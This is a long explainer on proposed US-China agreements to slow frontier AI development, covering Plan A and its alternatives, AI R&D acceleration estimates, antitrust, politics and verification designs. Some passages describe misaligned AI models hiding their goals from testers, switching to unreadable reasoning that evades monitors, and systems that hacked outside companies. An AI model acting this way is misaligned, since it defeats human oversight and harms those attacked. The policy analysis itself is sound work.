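# Slowdown deals between AI developers and governments, and how such agreements weaken or end

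## What a slowdown deal is and why it is proposed

A slowdown deal is an agreement among governments that binds AI developers to limits on how fast the capabilities of their systems may grow. The best-known proposal would bind the United States and China, and through them the companies that build the most advanced systems. No such deal exists as of December 2026. Supporters expect that AI systems will soon do most of the research that improves AI, and that progress will then be too fast for anyone to check whether the resulting systems are safe.

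### How AI speeds up AI research

AI developers train and run their systems on compute, the computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in large data centres. The world's supply doubles about every seven months, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI that accompanies *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given moment. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies use around half their compute for research and development rather than for serving customers, as Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

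AI does a growing share of that research. Models write training code, run experiments and help researchers decide what to try next. The most detailed outside measurement of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys at Anthropic, a leading developer, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace.

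The "twice" estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI help. Readers outside Anthropic cannot repeat this judgement because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

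An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. A better model does research faster, which produces a still better model sooner. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, many years of progress at the current rate would then fit into months under some economic models. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has written a scenario of what might happen if nobody slows down. As Hamamoto summarises it, AI software research runs at 5 times today's speed in early 2030, 25 times by the middle of that year and 2,000 times by the end of it. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, arrives early in 2031. Most of the disagreement about slowdown deals is over whether the factor of two that METR measured will lead to the factor of 2,000 in this scenario.

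### What counts as a slowdown deal

A slowdown deal binds more than one government and limits the speed of AI development. Several measures with similar names do only one of these, or neither.

A company can delay a model by itself, but only for as long as it is willing to let its rivals gain on it. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). OpenAI says in its blueprint for a federal framework that no one company should decide the pace of AI.

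An ordinary safety law binds companies, but it mostly governs what they must test, publish or report and leaves them to choose how fast they develop AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares rules of this general kind, including the European Union's AI Act and bills in several US states. A country can also limit the speed of development at home. One idea in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, is to let developers automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo thinks such rules would slow Chinese developers too, since much of their progress builds on American progress. The rules would still not commit the Chinese government to anything.

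A pause stops capability growth at a set level, while a slowdown limits its speed. The two need many of the same mechanisms, and a slowdown may include pauses, so people mix up the terms in public debate. Staff at the frontier companies have used a vaguer word, "pacing". More than 1,000 of them signed an open letter in July 2026, and IFP, another Washington think tank, later counted over 1,300 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a deal.

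### Plan A and its alternatives

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown deal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a year-by-year story. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries declare their compute and stop all new training runs while inspectors begin work, and most other countries join. Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise together, and nearly all research is public. Progress in the early 2030s is fast but supervised. Around 2035, when the best systems match top human experts in every field, the parties hold capabilities at that level and concentrate on safety. In 2040 they cautiously resume development towards superintelligence. If the deal breaks down before then, each side can disable or destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute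 destruction (MACD).

This is a plan for a controlled takeoff, in which AI goes from human-level to superintelligence over a period of years and governments can halt the process along the way. It is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Economists are often scornful of that figure, but the plan can probably work without it.

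Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives several reasons to keep advancing AI under a slowdown deal and to finish within a decade or two. The deal may collapse, or a covert project (a secret AI programme that a party runs in breach of the deal) may catch up. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous system on a university department's hardware, inspectors are unlikely to find it.

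The alternatives also go by letters, which began as internal shorthand, according to the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead, and spends the extra time on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American developers give up some of their lead, a few months at most, to do safety work without letting China pass them. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with a small share of resources (at least 1%) for safety. Plan S shuts down frontier AI development, for decades in its stronger versions. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and grants that it might be better than Plan A. It still recommends Plan A because it thinks even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

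The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its authors think the plan is unlikely to happen, though reports of their odds differ. 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". Hamamoto, who worked from the scenario's supplement comparing the plans, gives 3–15% as the range across five of the six authors. The looser wording of the first figure may explain the gap. All five rate Plan D the most likely path, at 25–50%.

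Their estimates of how safe Plan A would be have also changed. Greenblatt (2025), an earlier sketch of the lettered plans by one of the six, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% given ten years of strong international cooperation. The individual estimates published with the 2026 scenario imply 19–30%. The two versions may define the plan slightly differently, and the figures are guesses that are not precise to the percentage point. The ranking of the plans is more stable. Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A, 50% under the more forceful kind of Plan B, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D.

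### What the time is for

Most of the time in a slowdown would go to alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Kokotajlo thinks a few months will not be enough, mainly because some failures stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong goals may recognise the mismatch and conceal it until it no longer needs to, and ordinary testing would then miss it. He also expects development to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to redo a training run with a different design. He told 80,000 Hours that even a decade would probably be too short with human researchers alone, but he finds a few years plausible with a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

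This is why Plan A lets AI reach expert level before holding it there. Lifland's estimates show how much the case for the plan depends on AI labour. The period between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over is about six times as long under Plan A as under Plan D (six years against one), but it includes 5,000 times as much safety research (a million researcher-years against 200).

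Nobody has yet confirmed that the AI systems meant to solve alignment are themselves aligned. Astral Codex Ten's answer is to rely at first on control, which means getting useful work from AI systems while assuming that they might misbehave. The systems would run in sealed data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them, and human monitors would investigate anything suspicious. Nobody involved expects this to contain a superintelligence, which is why development would stop at expert level. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not think the approach would get that far. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares's view that people who work on alignment with AI help are likely to converge on wrong answers and then proceed anyway. Soares would support Plan A mainly because it might frighten governments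 into Plan S.

One objection to a slowdown is that researchers won't learn how to make AI safe just by having more time. The commentator Maxwell Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned from a halt in 2023 about making Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model of 2026, safe. This is a good objection to a pause at a low level of capability, because researchers would have only weak systems to study. It applies much less to a slowdown in which capabilities keep rising, and Thomas Larsen, the lead author of Plan A, made a similar argument in reply.

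Time also lets developers accept a "safety tax", the extra cost or lost efficiency of using a safer kind of AI system. Kokotajlo compares it to seat belts and airbags, which cost carmakers money to fit. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of bad intent. If a model that reasoned in an unreadable internal code turned out to be more capable, a developer in a close race would be under pressure to switch, and any developer that kept the readable version would fall behind. A deal that holds everyone to the same pace removes most of that disadvantage.

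The rest of the time is for institutions to adapt. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare". He means preparing for mass unemployment, the risk of war between powers that fear falling behind, and the possibility that one or two companies or governments will control most of the world's expert labour. Plan A addresses the last of these by letting other companies and countries catch up to the frontier, which published research and a shared ceiling would make fairly easy. These concerns would remain even if alignment were easy, because it would still matter who controlled the AI systems.

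### The objection that superintelligence is not near

The case for a slowdown deal assumes that superintelligence could arrive soon and would be extremely powerful, a premise many people reject. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A very implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would bring anything close to unlimited power. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that returns to AI research diminish so steeply that runaway progress is improbable, and that the plan's controls on compute and research are "a recipe for authoritarianism". Mowshowitz, who collected these replies, disagrees with them but accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A and anything like it. Alexander likewise concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI is on course for nothing more than some useful inventions in the 2040s.

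Sceptics therefore see a deal as a burden without a benefit. If AI was never going to reach the ceiling, the ceiling would hold nothing back, but the parties would still have to accept foreign inspectors in data centres, state control over who may buy chips, the publication of trade secrets and, in Plan A, a stop to all new training for most of the first year. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence is near, *H* the harm that a deal would prevent if it is, and *C* the burden of the deal. The deal is worth having when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Some supporters argue that *H* is so large that even a small *p* is enough. Mowshowitz does not find that obvious, since the burdens are real whether or not superintelligence is near, and could grow if the controls went wrong.

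Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he cannot tell which world he is in. He suggests that both camps agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have crossed so many earlier red lines.

Evidence from late 2026 weakens the sceptics' case but does not settle the argument. Naam's case depends on diminishing returns slowing progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and a doubling at one company is compatible with a curve that flattens later. The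 AI Futures Project has also tended to predict progress too early. When it graded its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, against the events of 2025, it found that progress had come at about 65% of the speed it had assumed. An error of that size would delay superintelligence by some years rather than several decades.

### Dissolution and impairment

Even if one accepts the premise, the amount of *H* a deal would prevent depends on whether the deal keeps working. "Deal decline" is the general term for when it doesn't.

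A deal dissolves when one party withdraws, the agreed term runs out, or the parties openly stop complying, and everybody can see that the limit has gone. It can also be impaired, meaning that it stays in force but no longer limits much. Suppose governments cap the compute a developer may use in training, and researchers then find a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the chips. Capabilities rise sharply even though every data centre still passes inspection. Regulators who approve weak safety arguments, or an undetected covert project, can also impair a deal without any change to the treaty text.

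Withdrawal from a deal and a slow loss of its effect call for different remedies. MACD works only if some government declares that the deal has ended and acts on it. Withdrawal provides an occasion for this, but a slow loss of effect may never do so, and governments that believe they are protected have little reason to prepare for a race that has already restarted. An impaired deal at least leaves the inspectors in place and the two governments talking, so they can tighten the limit if they notice the problem in time. After dissolution, they would have to negotiate a new deal from scratch while developers raced with whatever chips and unused algorithms had accumulated during the old one, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder".

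## Who would have to agree, and what each would gain and give up

In a slowdown deal, governments promise each other to keep AI development below some limit, and each uses its own laws to hold its developers to that limit. A US-China treaty would not slow development if neither government could make its companies obey it. Other countries matter too, because a few of them make the chips and chipmaking machines that every developer depends on, and others host large data centres.

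### Why no developer can slow down alone

Many of the people who build frontier AI want governments to step in. On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among its very senior signatories. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want to be able to slow down later, with someone neutral checking that everyone else does too, but don't want a pause now.

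The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race. If one slows down, the other can take its customers by racing, and if one races, the other loses ground by slowing down. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with the outcome they like less. They can escape this if someone with authority over both penalizes racing.

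Anthropic has since tried slowing down by itself. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate could be well off, but one would expect a small effect when every rival keeps going and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research.

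An AI company can clearly slow down alone for a few weeks, but this gives the world very little extra time. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training new models after their systems hacked outside companies in July, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed down before and would do so again.

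A binding deal would let developers spend longer on safety without falling behind competitors, and some of their staff think the stakes are enormous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. In return, the companies would have to admit inspectors, let governments decide what they may train and, under Plan A, publish nearly all their research. The leading companies would lose most from publishing, since investors are paying for their lead. The AI Futures Project expects them to oppose Plan A strongly.

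AI developers have the means to obstruct a slowdown deal. By Axios' count, roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on AI, so a government that slows the companies down also hurts many people's savings. Developers can also lobby against rules that they support in public. The New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, while OpenAI says it is building safeguards that governments have yet to require.

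Smaller companies worry instead that a deal would favor rich ones. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that rich companies can most easily meet the heavy testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he fears a few companies and countries controlling AI more than he fears powerful AI itself. Plan A's shared research would address part of this concern, but a deal that limited capabilities and kept methods secret could make the problem worse.

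### What competitors may agree among themselves

If no company can slow down first, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that their suggested yardstick was a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle to this kind of agreement.

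Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some of these outright, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They assess others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back their better models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

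Good intentions would not necessarily protect a slowdown agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back work on pollution controls, and they settled. If the government sued AI companies over a slowdown agreement, it would make the same complaint that rivals had agreed not to out-develop each other, even though the AI companies would be delaying a hazard rather than a safety improvement.

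Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down on its own. Companies may also lobby the government together, which covers the July letter, and they may usually share safety research or write common testing standards, provided these do not become a cover for limiting what anyone sells. Congress has made joint research ventures less risky by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason. For a real limit on development, though, the companies would want the government's protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Nobody has tested whether it would cover a long slowdown of AI. A statute that ordered each company to slow down would be safer, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Anthropic seems aware of the difficulty, since it asked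 this summer for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

### The United States

An American president could start a deal but would need other people to complete it. The executive branch would negotiate with Beijing, locate the country's compute, order the companies to stay under the limit, and let foreign inspectors check that they comply. It would gain verifiable restraint from China and more time before AI systems become too capable for anyone to control. It would give up some or all of the American lead in AI.

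The administration already has more power over developers than its rhetoric suggests. In the early summer of 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and it got OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages. The Center for American Progress calls this a secret, de facto licensing system. But the system acts on finished models, and a slowdown deal would require power over training and research, which happen inside the company months earlier.

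President Donald Trump does not currently want such a deal. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said the same month that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Taken at face value, that objection would no longer apply if China agreed to pause too. The Center for American Progress allows that Washington might then agree, but also that it might still refuse. Refusal looks more likely for now, because in November, after two rounds of summit talks about AI, Bessent was still saying that American labs had to keep their lead.

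Even a president who wanted a deal could be blocked by many others, whom Dave Friedman lists in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A's politics. Congress writes the laws and controls the money. Courts would hear claims from the owners of laboratories and data centres that the government had violated their property or constitutional rights. State governments influence energy supply and construction. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which in practice means support from both parties. A president can avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but a successor can drop that more easily than a treaty.

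Congress has begun to consider domestic AI rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
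| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would give the government the power that a slowdown deal needs. It is also the least advanced, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The other two could still help, because a regulator that already has staff and access to the companies could enforce a limit much sooner than one Congress still had to create. None is law yet, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Republicans lost ground in the November midterms, which may improve the bills' chances, though Trump could veto them.

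### China

The Chinese government could order its companies to slow down with much less trouble from courts or legislators, but it would find inspection harder to accept. A deal would require independent audits, truthful disclosure of work linked to the military, and limits on the Communist Party's discretion that are credible to outsiders. Friedman argues that China is poorly suited to all three, though it is good at financing infrastructure and directing firms.

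A deal like Plan A would give China American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, neither of which it has today. China would also want chips. Loosening American export controls was one of Xi's top requests before the September summit, according to Roytburg. But relief on chips would be worth less to Beijing than that request suggests. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which gives a Chinese academic view, reports that Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Beijing disliked the conditions, which included giving the US government a share of the revenue and testing the chips in the US, where Beijing feared someone might tamper with them. Chinese-made AI chips also already had over 41% of China's market in 2025.

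The Center for American Progress argues that the Party also has a selfish reason to worry about AI, because a rogue system causing chaos across the country could threaten its hold on power. It adds that Beijing probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from a rushed American lab than from a Chinese one. If so, China has a stronger interest in slowing American developers than in slowing its own.

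China can block a deal by keeping inspectors out. It could also undermine one by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, and Beijing has made them central to its AI diplomacy. No government can take back a model once it is public, so a deal would have to restrict some future releases. Some experts think Xi hinted at such restrictions in July, when he called for AI to be "secure and controllable". He was speaking at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

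Before the September dialogue, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks. Under the post's two principles, the talks must distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and any rules that the United States proposes must apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already largely meets the second principle, since its informal licensing covers American models and exempts Chinese open-weight ones. The first is much harder to meet because, under a slowdown deal, a model that one government sees as a security threat may also be the one that gives the other its lead.

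### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first held an intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Fudan account, a planned second round never took place after Trump returned to office, and the two presidents agreed to revive the talks in Beijing in May 2026.

The new dialogue opened in New York in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng days before Xi's state visit. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. AI is therefore being discussed alongside tariffs and farm exports. That could make it easier to trade concessions across these issues,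 but a dispute over soybeans could also hold up cooperation on AI safety.

At the summit the two presidents agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. They left unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's own statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

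The two governments also disagree publicly about where the talks should lead. Xi, standing next to Trump at the White House, said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI alone. Xi's remarks do not support that claim, although he has not publicly proposed limiting the speed of development.

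On November 10, Bessent described a slightly larger agenda, saying the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which goes further than a 2024 statement that covered only nuclear weapons. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

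None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could still help a later deal, because inspectors and negotiators will need contacts on the other side. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Countries that make chips or host data centres

Nvidia and other American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, but they rely on factories and suppliers abroad. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

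Under a slowdown deal, these companies would have to report who buys their products and turn away buyers who refuse inspection, and their governments would have to enforce this. Each could weaken the deal by declining, because a country planning a covert project would need chips that nobody had counted. Friedman expects them to ask for security guarantees, access to the technology, exemptions, or a share of the industry's profits in return. Washington's experience suggests that worldwide participation would not be as "surprisingly easy" as the AI Futures Project thinks. American legislators are still working on a bill, the MATCH Act, to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with their own, even though those governments are friendly and the policy is aimed at a common rival.

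Taiwan is the most awkward case. Beijing claims the island and would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan's government as an equal party, but a count of the world's AI chips would be useless if it left out the island's factories. Negotiators could probably avoid this objection by having TSMC report through the United States or a technical body, though they would still be writing rules for a place over which the two main parties might go to war.

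The chip countries' power over China is also likely to shrink. Chinese factories make fewer and worse chips, but they are expanding, and the Dutch and the Taiwanese have no say over the additional chips they make. A deal would then have to rely on Beijing to report its own production. This is a reason to seek a deal sooner, while most advanced chips still pass through a few companies outside China.

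Countries that host data centres would have to admit inspectors, and would have to accept much more in some designs. Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction, so it would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient pieces of land. A host would get investment, jobs and perhaps access to some of the compute, but its territory would contain a potential military target that two larger powers had deliberately left vulnerable. It could refuse the site, cut off the electricity or seize the machines in a crisis. A sensible host would also want a say in when anyone may attack the data centre.

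Poorer countries have less power to block a deal but could decline to join it. At the Security Council, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A deal that denied these countries access to advanced AI would give them a reason to host developers who wanted to avoid its restrictions.

### Whether any terms suit both sides

Friedman's main objection is that a deal cannot meet the demands of both China and the United States, the two most important parties. The shared algorithms and catch-up time that would attract China are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to contain China, with inspections added. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who leads, who sets the limits and who benefits afterwards.

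Better inspection would not remove this problem, because it would help a government check whether the other side is keeping its promises without making the terms any more attractive. Friedman also rejects the idea that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand superintelligence. They might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that they must share with foreigners.

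One reply is that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the leader does. If American developers automate their research first, even a gap of a few months could become impossible to close, and China would have a lot to gain from a slowdown if it expected this. But China may not expect it. The Fudan article cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026, and China ahead in robotics and energy infrastructure. If China did catch up, its interest in a deal would fade while America's grew. The argument therefore explains why one side might want a deal at any given time, but not why the other would agree.

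The risk of an AI takeover gives both the United States and China a reason to agree to a slowdown. Suppose AI will produce large benefits for the two countries to divide, but a takeover would leave both with nothing. The United States expects a share *s* of the benefits from a race and a share *t* under a deal, and China gets the rest in each case. Let *r* be the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race and *d* the chance under a deal. The United States does better with the deal if *t* × *d* > *s* × *r*, and China does better if (1 − *t*) × *d* > (1 − *s*) × *r*. Some division satisfies both whenever *d* > *r*, and the range of acceptable divisions widens as *d* rises relative to *r*.

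The room to bargain depends on how much safer each government thinks a deal is than a race. Lifland's estimates put the chance of a safe outcome at 72% with a deal (*d*, Plan A) and 25% with a race (*r*, Plan D). If the United States expects 80% of the benefits from a race, it should accept any deal that leaves it more than 28%, and China should accept anything above 7%. That leaves about 65 percentage points to bargain over. If both governments instead thought a race was 95% safe and a deal 98% safe, the United States would want at least 78% and China at least 19%. That would leave about three percentage points, and the cost of inspections could easily exceed that.

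How a deal divides the benefits and concessions also depends on which government is more worried. If Beijing accepted Lifland's numbers and Washington accepted the complacent ones, a deal would still be possible, but the United States would keep at least 78% of the benefits and China would make nearly all the concessions. Friedman expects Beijing to call such a deal containment, though a frightened China might sign it anyway.

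This calculation makes a deal look easier to reach than it would be. It assumes that each government cares about how much it gets, not whether it gets more than its rival. But Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". The calculation also assumes that each side would believe the other's promises about future shares. A deal that lets China catch up would strengthen its position in later negotiations, and nothing would oblige it to settle for the share it accepted when it was weaker.

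Friedman is right that a common fear does not automatically produce acceptable terms, but he gives too little weight to how much a strong enough fear would widen the range of acceptable terms. He suggests starting with incident hotlines, common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, access to declared civilian data centres and some conditional relief on chips, and treating something like Plan A as a distant possibility. The two governments have so far taken roughly the first of these steps. Whether they have time for the rest depends on how soon AI can automate its own development, since a gradual approach that takes ten years would be no use if that happens in three.

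## What a deal limits and how compliance is checked

Even if the United States and China agreed on who gives up what, they would still need a limit that each country's inspectors could check in the other. Nobody can measure the speed of AI development directly, so a deal has to limit a proxy, such as the amount of computation in a training run or a model's score on a test. The choice of proxy affects how easily inspectors can check the limit and how soon it goes out of date.

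### Three designs

The strictest design is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its main limit is set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would affect developers immediately, because some models from 2025 already exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train better ones, possibly for decades. The treaty is therefore a pause, but a slowdown deal could use most of the same mechanisms.

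MIRI's treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit fits the thresholds fairly well. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, a reasonable rough estimate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

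Plan A mainly limits what models can do. Companies would keep training new ones, but only in licensed data centres that both governments audit, and only up to a capability limit that the governments would raise jointly. Most of the permitted progress would come from adding chips, because the governments would hold back new algorithms. Chips are easier for inspectors to monitor than algorithms, which people can memorise and take elsewhere. Plan A has no global regulator. 80,000 Hours says each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could see what the others were doing.

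In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, propose "whole-lab inspection" and leave the exact limit on AI development open. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the main AI companies in both countries. They could walk around, question staff and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Governments could then restrict AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves, or post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills.

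| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | Capabilities of models and new algorithms | Automated AI research and post-training |
| Unit | FLOP, H100-equivalents, banned topics | Tested capabilities, banned practices | Hours agents may work alone, compute for internal use, gains from post-training |
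| Who checks | Inspectors, plus each country's intelligence agencies | American and Chinese auditors, monitoring devices and the public | American and Chinese inspectors inside companies |
| Who may change the limit | An Executive Council, at first the US and China | The two governments, by bargaining | The governments, with no stated procedure |

The designs overlap. Whole-lab inspection is mostly a way to check compliance, and governments could use it to enforce a limit from either of the other two designs.

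### Why the unit matters

Compute is the easiest of these things to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI needs compute, and that governments can control where the hardware goes or modify how it works. Inspectors can also estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. AI inside small devices is much harder to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

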